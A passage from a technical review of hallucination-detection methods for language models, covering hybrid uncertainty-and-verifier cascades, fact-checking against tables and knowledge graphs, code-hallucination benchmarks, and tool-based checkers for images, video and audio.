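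Semantic entropy did badly in UniFact, even though it should solve the phrasing problem. Its best AUC was 0.552, and its AUC fell below 0.5 in five of the 12 tests. On Llama's PopQA answers the AUC was 0.314, which means the method usually ranked sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) found the method well suited to short answers that retrieved text supports. The poor results may therefore come from UniFact's settings or implementation.

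Confident mistakes are harder to fix. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that repeatedly denied that 3691 is a prime number, twice claiming it was divisible by 7 and 13. When they rephrased the question, the model gave the right answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined financial questions that a model had answered the same way all eight times, and found that the performance of error-detection signals based on the output fell toward chance. A classifier that read the model's activations before it answered still had an AUC of 0.70–0.73 on one dataset.

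The cause of an error affects which check can find it. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, argue that uncertainty is best for detecting errors caused by unstable reasoning, and external evidence for those caused by unreliable knowledge. A model may also have learned the relevant facts but follow a misleading cue. In their example, a question asks for a musician on Warner Bros. Records who was not associated with the All-Stars. The model answers Eric Clapton, who was associated with them, instead of Rod Stewart, possibly because it links Clapton more strongly with the label. Their detector reruns the question without its most influential phrase. It reached an AUC of 0.910 on questions whose facts the model had learned, so some confident errors can be found without a document.

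### Measuring complementarity

Su and colleagues used three measures to test whether internal detectors and verifiers make different mistakes. Disagreement is the share of answers that exactly one of two detectors classifies correctly. Oracle gain is the improvement over the better detector that would come from always picking whichever of the two was right. The correction rate is the chance that one detector is right when the other is wrong, averaged over both directions.

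The first three rows below give their averages over pairs of detectors. The last two show what useless detectors would score if half the answers were hallucinated.

| Pair | Disagreement | Oracle gain | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two internal detectors | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.503 |
| Two verifiers | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.496 |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.144 | 0.634 |
| Two coin flips | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
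| One flags everything, one flags nothing | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Mixed pairs score highest among the real detectors on all three measures, but coin flips score higher on the first two. Two coins disagree half the time, and at least one is right 75% of the time, 25 percentage points more often than either coin alone. Some of UniFact's internal detectors were not much better than coins, and 26 of 156 results had AUCs below 0.5. Weak detectors like these can increase disagreement without adding information.

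The correction rate of 0.634 is better evidence, though it also depends on accuracy. If two detectors make independent errors, each corrects the other's errors at a rate equal to its own accuracy. Treating the three averages for mixed pairs as if they described a single pair gives accuracies of about 74% and 60%, with both detectors wrong on 11.5% of answers, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent. The same rough calculation gives 15% compared with 9% for two internal detectors, and 17% compared with 12% for two verifiers, so the mixed pairs do seem to share fewer errors.

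Even a perfect correction rate doesn't prove that combining two detectors would work. A detector that flags everything corrects every error of one that flags nothing, but no way of combining their outputs can show which claims are hallucinated. This is why *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claims, treats its oracle as an upper bound that nobody could deploy.

Combining signals can help much less than the differences in their errors suggest. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) found that weaker internal signals were right on a third to a half of the answers that the strongest signal got wrong. Combining the signals raised AUC by only 0.016 to 0.021 on new sets of simple factual questions.

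### An average and a cascade

Su and colleagues then built two kinds of hybrid. The first takes an equal-weight average of the scores from an internal detector and a verifier, and they tried four such pairs. The second is a cascade in which the Qwen verifier searches with the question and answer, then decides whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it, or is insufficient. The system uses LNPE only when the evidence is insufficient, and otherwise accepts the verifier's verdict.

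The table compares both hybrids with their own parts and with the best of all 17 single methods.

| Test | LNPE | Qwen verifier | Average of the two | Cascade | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bridge | 0.699 | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Llama, 2Wiki comparison | 0.765 | 0.571 | 0.690 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| Llama, HotpotQA comparison | 0.754 | 0.660 | 0.754 | 0.799 | 0.754 |
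| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.737 | 0.754 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.763 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.585 | 0.487 | 0.539 | 0.809 | 0.826 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.702 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.767 |
| Qwen, bridge | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, 2Wiki comparison | 0.739 | 0.588 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 0.745 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA comparison | 0.721 | 0.769 | 0.823 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.682 | 0.747 | 0.803 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
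| Qwen, PopQA | 0.624 | 0.683 | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.812 | 0.860 | 0.818 | 0.812 |

Su and colleagues claim that hybrids consistently beat every individual method. The best of the five hybrids does beat the best single method in 10 of 12 tests, but only when the best hybrid is picked separately for each test after seeing the results. The cascade hybrid alone beats the best single method in 7 of 12. Three of those wins are by less than 0.01 AUC, which is smaller than the standard error of roughly 0.02 for an AUC near 0.7 with 500 answers.

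However, the best single method is also chosen after the results are known, and from a longer list. A developer has to pick one method in advance, and the cascade is a good choice for this. It beats both of its parts in 9 of 12 tests, while the average of the two parts beats both in only 6. The cascade's mean AUC over all 12 tests is 0.76, compared with 0.69 for one of the BERT verifiers, the best single method by this measure.

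The cascade still fails when both of its parts fail. On Qwen's answers to bridge questions, LNPE and the verifier were both at chance, and so was the cascade, at 0.496. A detector trained on the model's internal representations reached 0.721 on the same answers, so those representations contained a useful signal that the cascade didn't use.

It is less clear why the cascade works. On Llama's PopQA answers, neither part had an AUC above 0.59, yet the cascade reached 0.809. Some of the gain may come from how the cascade treats missing evidence. Under the verifier's published prompt, the model counts information missing from the documents as a hallucination and returns a single number from 0 to 1. The cascade needs three verdicts, so it must either use another prompt or divide that number into ranges. Either change could improve the verifier even without entropy. An ablation could test this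 by giving every answer with insufficient evidence the same score instead of its LNPE, but Su and colleagues do not report one. They also don't report the AUC from averaging two internal detectors or two verifiers, which would show whether adding a different kind of source matters more than adding a second detector.

### Recognising missing evidence

The cascade depends on the verifier detecting when its evidence is insufficient, and verifiers are often bad at this. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a fact-checking competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Larger models may not help, since in *Veri-R1* (2025), verifiers with 7 or 8 billion parameters detected insufficient evidence less often than those with 3 billion. High confidence in a verdict of insufficient evidence also didn't reliably mean higher accuracy.

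One alternative is to check the search result before running the verifier. *MedFabric* (2026) tested a medical detector on an even mix of correct and wrong passages, and had it abstain when the passage shared too little vocabulary with the question. Macro-F1 on the remaining cases rose from 61.0 to 74.2, and 99% of them had the correct passage. However, the wrong passages were easy to filter out, because their average similarity to the question was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correct ones. A real search engine often returns passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer, and those would be harder to filter out.

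Fadeeva and colleagues avoid a strict choice between document and model. Their method, FRANQ, is for retrieval-augmented generation. It estimates the chance that a claim is true from the chance that the retrieved documents support it:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

If a claim has an 80% chance of being supported, and a 90% chance of being true if supported but a 30% chance if not, its overall chance of being true is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The calculation for a claim with partial support therefore uses both estimates, whereas the cascade would use only one.

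For claims in long answers, FRANQ estimates P(true | supported) from the probability the model gave the claim with the documents in its input. For P(true | unsupported), it removes the documents and measures the probability of the same words again. Removing the documents matters because a model becomes more confident in statements that appear in them, whether or not those statements are true. Its uncertainty with the documents present therefore partly reflects their content and is not a separate source of evidence.

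The probabilities also need calibration, since claims given a probability of 0.9 aren't necessarily correct 90% of the time. FRANQ learns the adjustment from labelled claims, separately for supported and unsupported ones. Fadeeva and colleagues report that it detects factual errors better than existing methods. Their long answers were to only 76 questions and came from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

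### Learned weights and larger models

No one appears to have directly replicated UniFact's hybrids on larger models. In the nearest large test, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers to combine token probabilities, agreement between samples and a model's assessment of answers. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, but no retrieval. The best learned combination beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, and about 100 labelled answers were enough to see a benefit. On one set of maths problems, the best combination raised the AUC for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.824 to 0.882, but on programming problems the gains were only 0.01 to 0.02.

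These results show that combining detectors can help without any external evidence, which makes the missing comparison in UniFact more important. The variety of signals mattered. Combinations of signals based mainly on sampled answers beat the best such signal in 19 of 20 short-answer settings, while combinations that used only token probabilities from one answer did so in 11 of 20. The learned weights also transferred fairly well to a different dataset from the same field, beating the best single signal in 23 of 28 tests. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between fields, such as from maths to factual questions, or between models.

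A few studies learn weights for different kinds of signals. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* includes token entropy and an entailment check among its signals. Entropy alone had an AUC of only 0.551, but it was computed with TinyLlama, a small model that had not written the text. It therefore measured TinyLlama's uncertainty, and the experiment does not show how much the writing model's own uncertainty would have added.

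Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues (2025), in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, combined a Wikipedia verifier with a BERT model trained on labelled examples to recognise hallucinated words. The BERT model usually did better than the verifier, but adding the verifier's results improved it. The full system ranked eighth of 44 in English and second of 33 in French. In learning to combine the two, the system also used parts of speech and whether a name in the answer appeared in the question, so Wikipedia may account for only part of the improvement.

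## Tables, knowledge graphs, code and tool output as evidence

Verifiers that search Wikipedia usually use its prose, but many facts also exist in a more structured form. A table's rows and columns show what each value measures, a knowledge graph names the relation between two things, and program code and tool output contain exact names and values. A verifier can use these sources to compare exact figures, follow a named relation, or count and subtract. It first has to match the claim to the right cell, node or line, and many of its errors come from this step.

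### Looking up the bridge's traffic

Suppose the traffic table for the fictional Aldermere Bridge has the caption "Average daily traffic in both directions, thousands of vehicles":

| Crossing | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermere Bridge | 60.3 | 41.2 |
| Aldermere Tunnel | 22.5 | 30.9 |

To check the claim that the bridge "carries 60,000 vehicles a day", a detector has to:

- find the row for the bridge, not the tunnel
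- choose the 2025 column, because the claim is in the present tense
- read the unit in the caption and convert 41.2 to 41,200
- check that the claim and the table both count traffic in both directions
- compare the two figures

The claimed figure is 46% too high, which is more than rounding could explain, so the table contradicts the claim. The detector would find 60,300 and accept the claim if it used the 2015 column by mistake, or if the table was out of date and ended in 2015. A detector can reduce this risk by reporting the year of the figure it used along with its verdict.

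Other claims need a calculation. "Traffic has fallen by about a third since 2015" is correct, since (60.3 − 41.2)/60.3 is 32%. Checking "It is the busiest crossing in the county" means finding the largest value in the column, and the table can confirm the claim only if it lists every crossing in the county.

In *TabFact*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested two ways of checking a statement against a table, using 118,000 statements about 16,000 Wikipedia tables. One method writes the table as text and gives it to a language model with the statement. The other translates the statement into a small program and runs it on the table. For the claim about the busiest crossing, the program would find the row with the highest 2025 value and test whether its name is "Aldermere Bridge".

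A program does the arithmetic exactly, but it returns a wrong answer if the translation picks the wrong column. *Logic-level Evidence Retrieval and Graph-based Verification Network for Table-based Fact Verification* (2021) therefore treats programs as additional evidence. It builds them from more than 50 predefined functions, filters them, and passes the useful ones to a verifier that also receives the table.

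TabFact gives the verifier the right table, but a detector in practical use usually has to find it. In *Joint Verification and Reranking for Open Fact Checking Over Tables*, Schlichtkrull, Karpukhin and colleagues (2020) trained one model to jointly rank candidate tables and judge the claim. It performed about as well as the best systems that were given the right table, and using several tables improved the results.

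### Matching a claim to a graph

To check the bridge's opening year against a knowledge graph, a detector turns the claim into a triple:

(Aldermere Bridge, opened, 1931)

The detector then looks for the bridge in the graph, a step called entity linking. If a footbridge in another town has the same name but opened in 1988, linking the claim to that footbridge makes a true claim look false. The detector also has to match the relation. The graph may store a completion date of 1930 and an official opening date of 1931, and only the opening date can be used to check the claim.

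If a knowledge graph has no opening date for a bridge, the right verdict on a claim about that date is "not enough information". If the graph does have a value, the verdict depends on whether the relation can have more than one. A bridge has only one official opening date, so a different year in the graph contradicts the claim. But a bridge can carry both a road and a railway, so a graph that lists only the road doesn't refute a claim about trains. If the county sells the bridge, a triple that names the county as its owner becomes wrong, unless the graph also stores the dates of ownership.

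Name matching also helps a search find the right page. The baseline system in *FEVEROUS*, whose evidence includes text and tables, looks for Wikipedia pages whose titles match names in the claim. It found 69% of the required pages and 55% of the required sentences and tables. Without name matching, coverage was 49%, but it is unclear whether that figure is for pages or for sentences and tables.

### Tables and sentences together

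*FEVEROUS* was the first large dataset for checking claims against sentences, tables or both. Aly, Guo and colleagues gave annotators a table or four consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and asked them to write claims. Other annotators then searched Wikipedia for evidence and chose a verdict. People wrote the 87,026 claims, so the dataset doesn't test how well a system detects a language model's own mistakes.

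A system gets a point for a claim only if its verdict is right and it has retrieved at least one complete set of evidence. These are the baseline results on the test set:

| Evidence used | Complete evidence found | Complete evidence and right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Tables only | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Adding tables to sentences raised the score by half, mostly because the system could find complete evidence for more claims. A system that reads only sentences gets no credit for a correct verdict if every complete set of evidence for the claim includes a table cell. When the systems did find complete evidence, the sentence-only system's verdict was right about 63% of the time and the combined system's 62%, so adding tables did not make the verdicts themselves more accurate.

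About a quarter of the annotators' evidence sets in the test data combine sentences and table cells, as the earlier claim about traffic per lane would require. The two single-source systems found complete evidence for at most 26% of claims between them, and the combined system found it for 29%. The difference of about 3 percentage points must come from claims that needed both sentences and cells.

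When given the annotators' own evidence, the baseline did well on supported claims (F1 of 0.89) and refuted ones (0.87), but poorly on "not enough information" (0.34). That last score was only 0.09 before the researchers added training examples, which they made by deleting a sentence or table from complete evidence. The baseline also had no component for arithmetic, although annotators named numerical reasoning as the main difficulty for about 10% of claims. Annotators found some of these claims hard too, and reached opposite verdicts when they made small mistakes in counting many cells.

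### Two ways of reading the same evidence

Developers usually convert tables into sentences, or sentences into tables, so that one model can process both. *Dual-Channel Evidence Fusion for Fact Verification over Texts and Tables* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this loses context. A cell that contains only "Won" means little without the names of the actor and the award in the same row.

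Their system converts the evidence in both directions. One channel turns table cells into sentences with the template "<column header> for <row header> is <cell value>" and gives all the sentences to a text model. The other channel puts the retrieved sentences into table cells, stacks everything into one large table and gives it to a model trained on tables. The system then joins the two numerical representations and predicts a verdict from the result:

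h = [h_text ; h_table]

Conversion can lose information. In the bridge example, the template would produce "2025 for Aldermere Bridge is 41.2", which doesn't identify the figure as traffic or give its unit. The table channel could keep the original layout, but the caption would still have to be part of the retrieved evidence.

The system scored 33.97% on the *FEVEROUS* test set, compared with 27.01% for the best earlier system. Most of the improvement came after retrieval. The system found complete evidence for 44.1% of claims, compared with 42.6% for the earlier system, but when the evidence was complete, its verdict was right about 77% of the time, up from 63%.

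It is harder to tell how much of this came from using two channels, because Hu and colleagues also raised retrieval precision from 7.7% to 14.8% and used a table model already trained on TabFact. Both channels also use the same retrieved evidence, so neither can supply a fact that the search missed.

Later systems combine the formats in other ways. *Bridging Textual and Tabular Worlds for Fact Verification* (2024) keeps text and tables in their original formats, encodes them separately and uses attention to relate the two. *Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning for Fact Checking over Texts and Tables* (2024) links pieces of evidence in a graph. The developers found that the graph alone could cause the model to overlook words such as "not", so they also encoded the evidence as plain text.

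### What KnowHalu's gains measure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowHalu*, tried something similar with sentences and triples. Their system checks a language model's answer in several steps:

- It tests whether the answer contains the specific thing the question asked for. "European languages" fails as an answer to a question about the main language of Barcelona, even though it isn't false.
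- It breaks the question into smaller ones and searches for passages about each. One version of a query includes the detail in the answer ("Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?"), and another leaves it out ("Who composed the score for 'Star Wars'?").
- A language model condenses the passages into short sentences and, separately, into triples.
- A language model judges the answer once with the sentences and once with the triples, as correct, incorrect or inconclusive.
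- The system normally keeps the verdict from whichever form was more accurate overall. It switches to the other verdict if the first is inconclusive, or if the first has low confidence and the other has high confidence.

The sentences and triples come from the same passages, so they are two forms of one source.

KnowHalu's reported gains in detection accuracy are 15.65 percentage points on questions and 5.50 on summaries. It was tested on 1,000 questions and 500 documents from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, each with one correct output and one hallucinated one. The 15.65-point gain matches the difference between KnowHalu with Starling-7B, a small open model (80.70%), and GPT-4 (65.05%). But KnowHalu had the benchmark's own passages for each question, while GPT-4 relied on memory. When KnowHalu had to search Wikipedia instead, its accuracy was 72.30%, 7.25 points above GPT-4's. The gain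 on summaries is the difference between KnowHalu with GPT-3.5 (68.5%) and GPT-4 (63.0%).

KnowHalu's gains on questions are larger when the methods compared use the same model and passages. With Starling-7B and the supplied passages, a simpler HaluEval prompt reached 61.00%, 19.7 points below KnowHalu. That prompt was a weak baseline, since with Wikipedia passages it reached 46.65%, which is worse than guessing on a balanced test.

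Combining the two forms accounts for little of the improvement:

| Task and model | Passages | Triples | Sentences | Both | Gain over better form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Starling-7B | Wikipedia | 66.85% | 69.05% | 72.30% | 3.25 |
| Questions, Starling-7B | Supplied | 75.45% | 79.15% | 80.70% | 1.55 |
| Questions, GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 69.60% | 65.25% | 72.05% | 2.45 |
| Questions, GPT-3.5 | Supplied | 77.85% | 72.30% | 80.30% | 2.45 |
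| Summaries, Starling-7B | Document | 62.8% | 66.1% | 67.3% | 1.2 |
| Summaries, GPT-3.5 | Document | 67.7% | 65.4% | 68.5% | 0.8 |

Triples worked better for GPT-3.5 and sentences for Starling-7B, so the best form depends on the model that reads it.

Even the largest gain, 3.25 points, may not show that sentences and triples catch different errors. With sentences alone, Starling-7B gave an inconclusive verdict on 5.3% of the hallucinated answers and 8.2% of the correct ones, and the accuracy figure counts all of these as mistakes. Replacing them with coin flips would raise expected accuracy by about 3.4 points. Adding triples raised the share of hallucinations caught only from 68.2% to 68.7%, while the share of correct answers accepted rose from 69.9% to 75.9%.

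Other parts of the system mattered more. Testing whether the answer was specific enough, which uses no external evidence, raised accuracy by 6.5 to 8 points. Using both versions of each query raised it by 3.5 points for sentences and 4.7 for triples. Better passages helped even more. With Starling-7B, the full system gained 8.4 points when it received the benchmark's passages instead of searching Wikipedia.

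### A detector for answers from a graph

Some question-answering systems search a knowledge graph for the part that seems relevant, then have a language model pick one or more entities from it as the answer. The model may still pick the wrong entity because it relies on what it learned in training or follows the wrong relation.

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) trains a small detector to label each node the language model chose as correct or hallucinated. The detector turns the names of nodes and relations into vectors, and marks which nodes appear in the question and which ones the model chose. It also adds a node for the question, linked to the entities the question mentions. A graph neural network then updates each node with information from its neighbours. After two rounds, a node can carry information from two links away, which is enough to connect a bridge to its designer's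 birthplace.

The detector joins the final vector h_a of a chosen node to a vector z_q for the question, and a small classifier turns them into the probability that the node is a hallucination:

p = σ(MLP([h_a ; z_q]))

Here MLP is the classifier, and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. KG-Guard needs no access to the answering model's internals, unlike detectors that measure attention to the graph.

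Sawczyn and colleagues tested it on two English question sets, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, and a Polish one, PUGG. Llama-4-Scout supplied the answers. The table gives F1 for hallucinations as a percentage:

| Detector | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Agreement with ten repeated answers | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained on triples as text | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
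| GPT-5-mini, with the graph and the model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Always "hallucinated" | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

KG-Guard has the best average rank, but on PUGG its F1 is only 0.8 points higher than that of always answering "hallucinated". F1 is a poor measure on PUGG and ComplexWebQuestions because about 72% of the answers in each are hallucinated. The area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure. A detector that guesses at random would score about 72%, while KG-Guard scored 94.2% on ComplexWebQuestions and 90.0% on PUGG.

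RoBERTa, a text model, is the most useful comparison for judging whether the graph structure helps, because it was trained on the same labels and received the same part of the graph as a list of triples. KG-Guard did far better on WebQSP and PUGG, but RoBERTa did slightly better on ComplexWebQuestions. On WebQSP and PUGG, RoBERTa did worse than always answering "hallucinated", so some of the gap may come from poor training rather than its input format.

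An ablation gives clearer evidence that the graph helps. Removing the graph and keeping only the question text lowered F1 by 11.4 points on WebQSP, 4.6 on ComplexWebQuestions and 2.0 on PUGG. Adding the answering model's summary of its reasoning to the question text did not make up for the loss.

KG-Guard needs a separately trained detector for each combination of answering model, search method and question-answering system, because each combination makes different mistakes. The training sets contained between 5,467 and 33,206 labelled answers. KG-Guard came first in five of six further tests with two other answering models, but Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new detector each time. The tests therefore show that the method works with different models, but they don't show that a detector trained for one model works with another.

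KG-Guard performs worse when it isn't trained on these particular mistakes. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same network on the same number of examples to recognise correct answers in the graph, and treated every other answer as a hallucination. F1 fell from 87.4 to 81.7 on ComplexWebQuestions and from 84.3 to 71.3 on PUGG.

The detector's output can also help correct answers. When the researchers told Llama-4-Scout which nodes KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again up to five times, F1 for the answers rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. The model receives the same part of the graph each time, so it can't recover an answer that the original search missed.

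### Errors in code and tool output

Coding agents are language models that edit software and run commands. A detector can check what they write against the project's files, library documentation and tool output, such as a list of failed tests. One wrong name can break a program even if the rest of the answer is right, so it helps if the detector marks the exact characters that are wrong.

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hallucination-detection benchmark with 74,285 new examples, about half of which contain hallucinations. The examples cover code, tool output, research papers, Wikipedia pages and READMEs, which are the introductory documents of software projects. The benchmark also includes existing data from RAGTruth and PsiloQA, two datasets of hallucinations in ordinary text.

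The new hallucinations were made by editing correct answers. For code, the correct answer was a real fix for a problem in a public software project. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, proposed a small change, such as replacing a method with a plausible one that doesn't exist. A program then made the replacement and recorded its exact position. In one example, the invented name "set_active_device" is the only part of the code that counts as hallucinated.

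The program rejected about half of the proposed code edits, for instance because they changed too much or because the supposedly invented name already appeared in the evidence. A correct answer may call a function from a file that the detector can't see, which would make the function look invented, so the researchers added definitions from the project and descriptions of library functions to the evidence.

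Kovács and colleagues trained a detector based on Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. They measured F1 by character. The detector scored 0.689 on the whole test set. The table compares it with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that had instructions but no training for this task:

| Evidence | Trained 2B detector | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.331 |
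| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| READMEs | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.658 |

Instructions written for code raised gpt-oss-120b's score on code to 0.212. The best untrained model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached 0.216. An earlier detector, LettuceDetect-large, scored 0.172. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes a model that labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported by the retrieved documents. The model was trained on RAGTruth, which contains no code.

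The large models often flagged correct new code because it did not appear in the project's files. A fix has to add something new, so the test is whether the change follows from the user's request and uses functions that exist. The detector had been trained on thousands of examples of this distinction.

The gap is also smaller when the detectors only have to decide whether an answer contains any hallucination. On this task, the trained detector's F1 on code was 0.835 and Nemotron's was 0.700, while flagging every answer would have given 0.67. Much of the trained detector's advantage therefore comes from locating errors precisely.

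The trained detector may have another advantage from its training. The test code came from different projects than the training code, but the same model inserted the errors in both, following the same rules. A detector could learn the typical features of these edits, such as short replacements that don't quite fit a human programmer's style. For the other new sources, a Qwen model made the edits and usually wrote the original answers too, and the trained detector is also from the Qwen family.

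The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. A trained model with only 307 million parameters scored 0.508 on code, more than twice Nemotron's score, so training on this kind of data mattered far more than size. The 2B detector scored lowest on RAGTruth, at 0.574, where people had labelled errors in text that language models wrote. That score may be lower for other reasons too, since the boundaries of a natural error are often harder to define than those of an inserted one.

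Kovács and colleagues checked all 2,038 code examples in the test set with help from another language model and kept 2,015. This makes the labels more reliable, but the errors are still artificial, so researchers would need to test the detector on mistakes that coding agents made themselves to learn how well it works in practice. A simple search for names that appear nowhere in the evidence would also be a useful baseline, because about a quarter of the hallucinated code examples contain invented names, which the construction rules required to be absent from the evidence.

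## Checking claims against images, video and audio

A text search can catch an invented function name because the claim and the evidence are both text. To check "the bridge has two towers" against a photograph, a hallucination detector first has to extract information from the image. An object detector can draw a box around each tower, and a program can count the boxes. Other software can read the name on a sign, and a vision-language model can answer questions about the scene. Any of these tools can misread a clear photograph, so the hallucination detector may check a true claim against incorrect information.

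### Giving the checker tools

UniHD is the tool-using system that Chen and colleagues built in 2024. Several later detectors use it as a baseline. It checks an answer in four steps:

- A vision-language model, either GPT-4V or Gemini Pro Vision, splits the answer into claims.
- For each claim, the model writes a query for every tool that could help, and "none" for the others.
- The tools run in parallel and return their results.
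- The same model receives the image, the claims and the results. It labels each claim as hallucinated or not and explains why.

UniHD uses Grounding DINO, an object detector, to find the objects named in a query and return their coordinates. It uses MAERec to read text in the image and a Google search to look up facts about the world. It has no separate tool for colours, positions and actions, so the vision-language model answers questions about those itself.

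Only the search adds a second source, such as an article that gives the year a bridge opened, while the other tools analyze the same photograph in different ways.

UniHD can also check images that a model generated from a written prompt. In that case it splits the prompt into claims, because a picture of one bicycle is wrong if the prompt specified two.

Chen and colleagues tested UniHD on MHaluBench, their set of 620 examples. It contains 200 image captions, 200 answers to questions about images and 220 generated images. They compared UniHD with self-checking, in which the same vision-language model judges the claims without tools. The table gives macro-F1 by claim:

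| Model and task | Self-check, no worked examples | Self-check, two worked examples | UniHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, image-to-text | 74.97 | 79.08 | 81.63 |
| GPT-4V, text-to-image | 75.45 | 80.67 | 85.82 |
| Gemini, image-to-text | 62.28 | 74.74 | 77.39 |
| Gemini, text-to-image | 52.99 | 71.58 | 75.38 |

UniHD scored 2.6 to 5.2 points higher than the better version of self-checking. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised scores by more than that in every comparison, and by far more with Gemini. Comparing UniHD only with a prompt without examples would have made the gain from the tools look much larger.

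Still, the tools caught errors that GPT-4V missed. On image-to-text outputs, GPT-4V caught 85.3% of hallucinated claims with the tools, up from 80.0% without them, and the share of sound claims it wrongly flagged rose only slightly, from 21.7% to 22.3%. On generated images, the share caught rose from 74.9% to 86.7%, and false alarms rose from 13.5% to 15.0%.

The improvement was clearest for errors about text in the image and about facts, where the tools supplied information that the model had trouble getting by itself. The tools hardly improved detection of wrong attributes, such as colours. This makes sense because the tool for attributes was the same vision-language model that made the final decision.

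Chen and colleagues describe two ways in which UniHD fails. Sometimes a tool returns wrong or useless evidence, which leads the model to a wrong verdict. In other cases the evidence is correct, but GPT-4V keeps its initial judgment. These failures are hard to fix together because a rule that forced the model to accept the tool's result would fix the second but make the first worse. Chen and colleagues illustrate each failure with a single case, so it isn't clear which is more common.

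Their scores also don't reflect mistakes in the first step, splitting an answer into claims, because the researchers gave UniHD claims they had already extracted.

### From pictures to video and sound

A claim about a video can depend on the order of events. To check "the man locks the door and then gets into the car", a detector has to find both events and compare their times, because either frame alone could be consistent with the claim even if the order is wrong. In audio, several sounds can overlap. If a recording contains traffic and a faint bell, a detector has to separate them before it can check a claim about the bell.

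Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, extended the tool-based approach to both. GPT-4.1 splits the text into claims, and several "expert" models check each one:

- For images, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro looks for objects. Three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1) judge attributes, relations and events.
- For video, GPT-4.1 turns each claim into a question, and three models look for the answer in the relevant frames.
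- For audio, three audio-language models judge the claim.

The experts take an equal-weight majority vote. A final judge, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, receives the result along with each expert's verdict, evidence and confidence, and chooses the label. The judge can overrule the majority if one expert has better evidence.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark has 10,000 samples and covers six tasks: describing an image, video or audio clip, and generating each from text. Half the samples involve images, 30% involve video and 20% audio. Three annotators reviewed every sample, and they kept only those on which all three annotators agreed, which removed about 24.3% of the initial samples. Many of the removed samples were probably hard to judge, so detectors may score lower on ordinary outputs than on this benchmark.

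The table gives OmniHallu's macro-F1 with two final judges. The baselines are UniHD with GPT-4.1 for images, self-checking by Qwen2.5-VL-72B for video, and self-checking by Qwen2-Audio-7B for audio.

| Task | Best baseline | OmniHallu, GPT-4.1 as judge | OmniHallu, GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 78.88 | 78.44 | 82.95 |
| Generating images | 78.45 | 76.79 | 81.81 |
| Describing video | 70.12 | 71.83 | 77.14 |
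| Generating video | 68.44 | 69.91 | 75.63 |
| Describing audio | 66.28 | 67.56 | 74.11 |
| Generating audio | 65.34 | 67.23 | 73.39 |

In every column, scores are highest for images and lowest for audio. Model size may explain part of this difference, so the scores don't prove that claims about sound are harder to check. The vision experts have over 70 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues point out that the audio experts are much smaller. When they replaced the large video experts with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, macro-F1 fell by 14 to 16 points. The gap between images and audio in the full system is only about 9 points, so better audio models might close much of it.

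Yang and colleagues read 50 misclassified samples for each task and found that the errors differed by medium. On images, the system mostly missed small or partly hidden objects and subtle differences in attributes. On video, it confused the order of events, missed intermediate steps or accepted a wrong cause, especially when the evidence was spread across distant frames. On audio, it had trouble separating overlapping sounds and interpreting ambiguous ones, and voting didn't help when all three experts made the same mistake.

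Across images, video and audio, wrong objects were the easiest errors to detect, followed by wrong attributes, wrong events and wrong relations. A detector can often check an object just by finding it, but to check a claim that the bicycle is behind the bench, it has to find both objects and work out how they are arranged.

### A better design or a better judge

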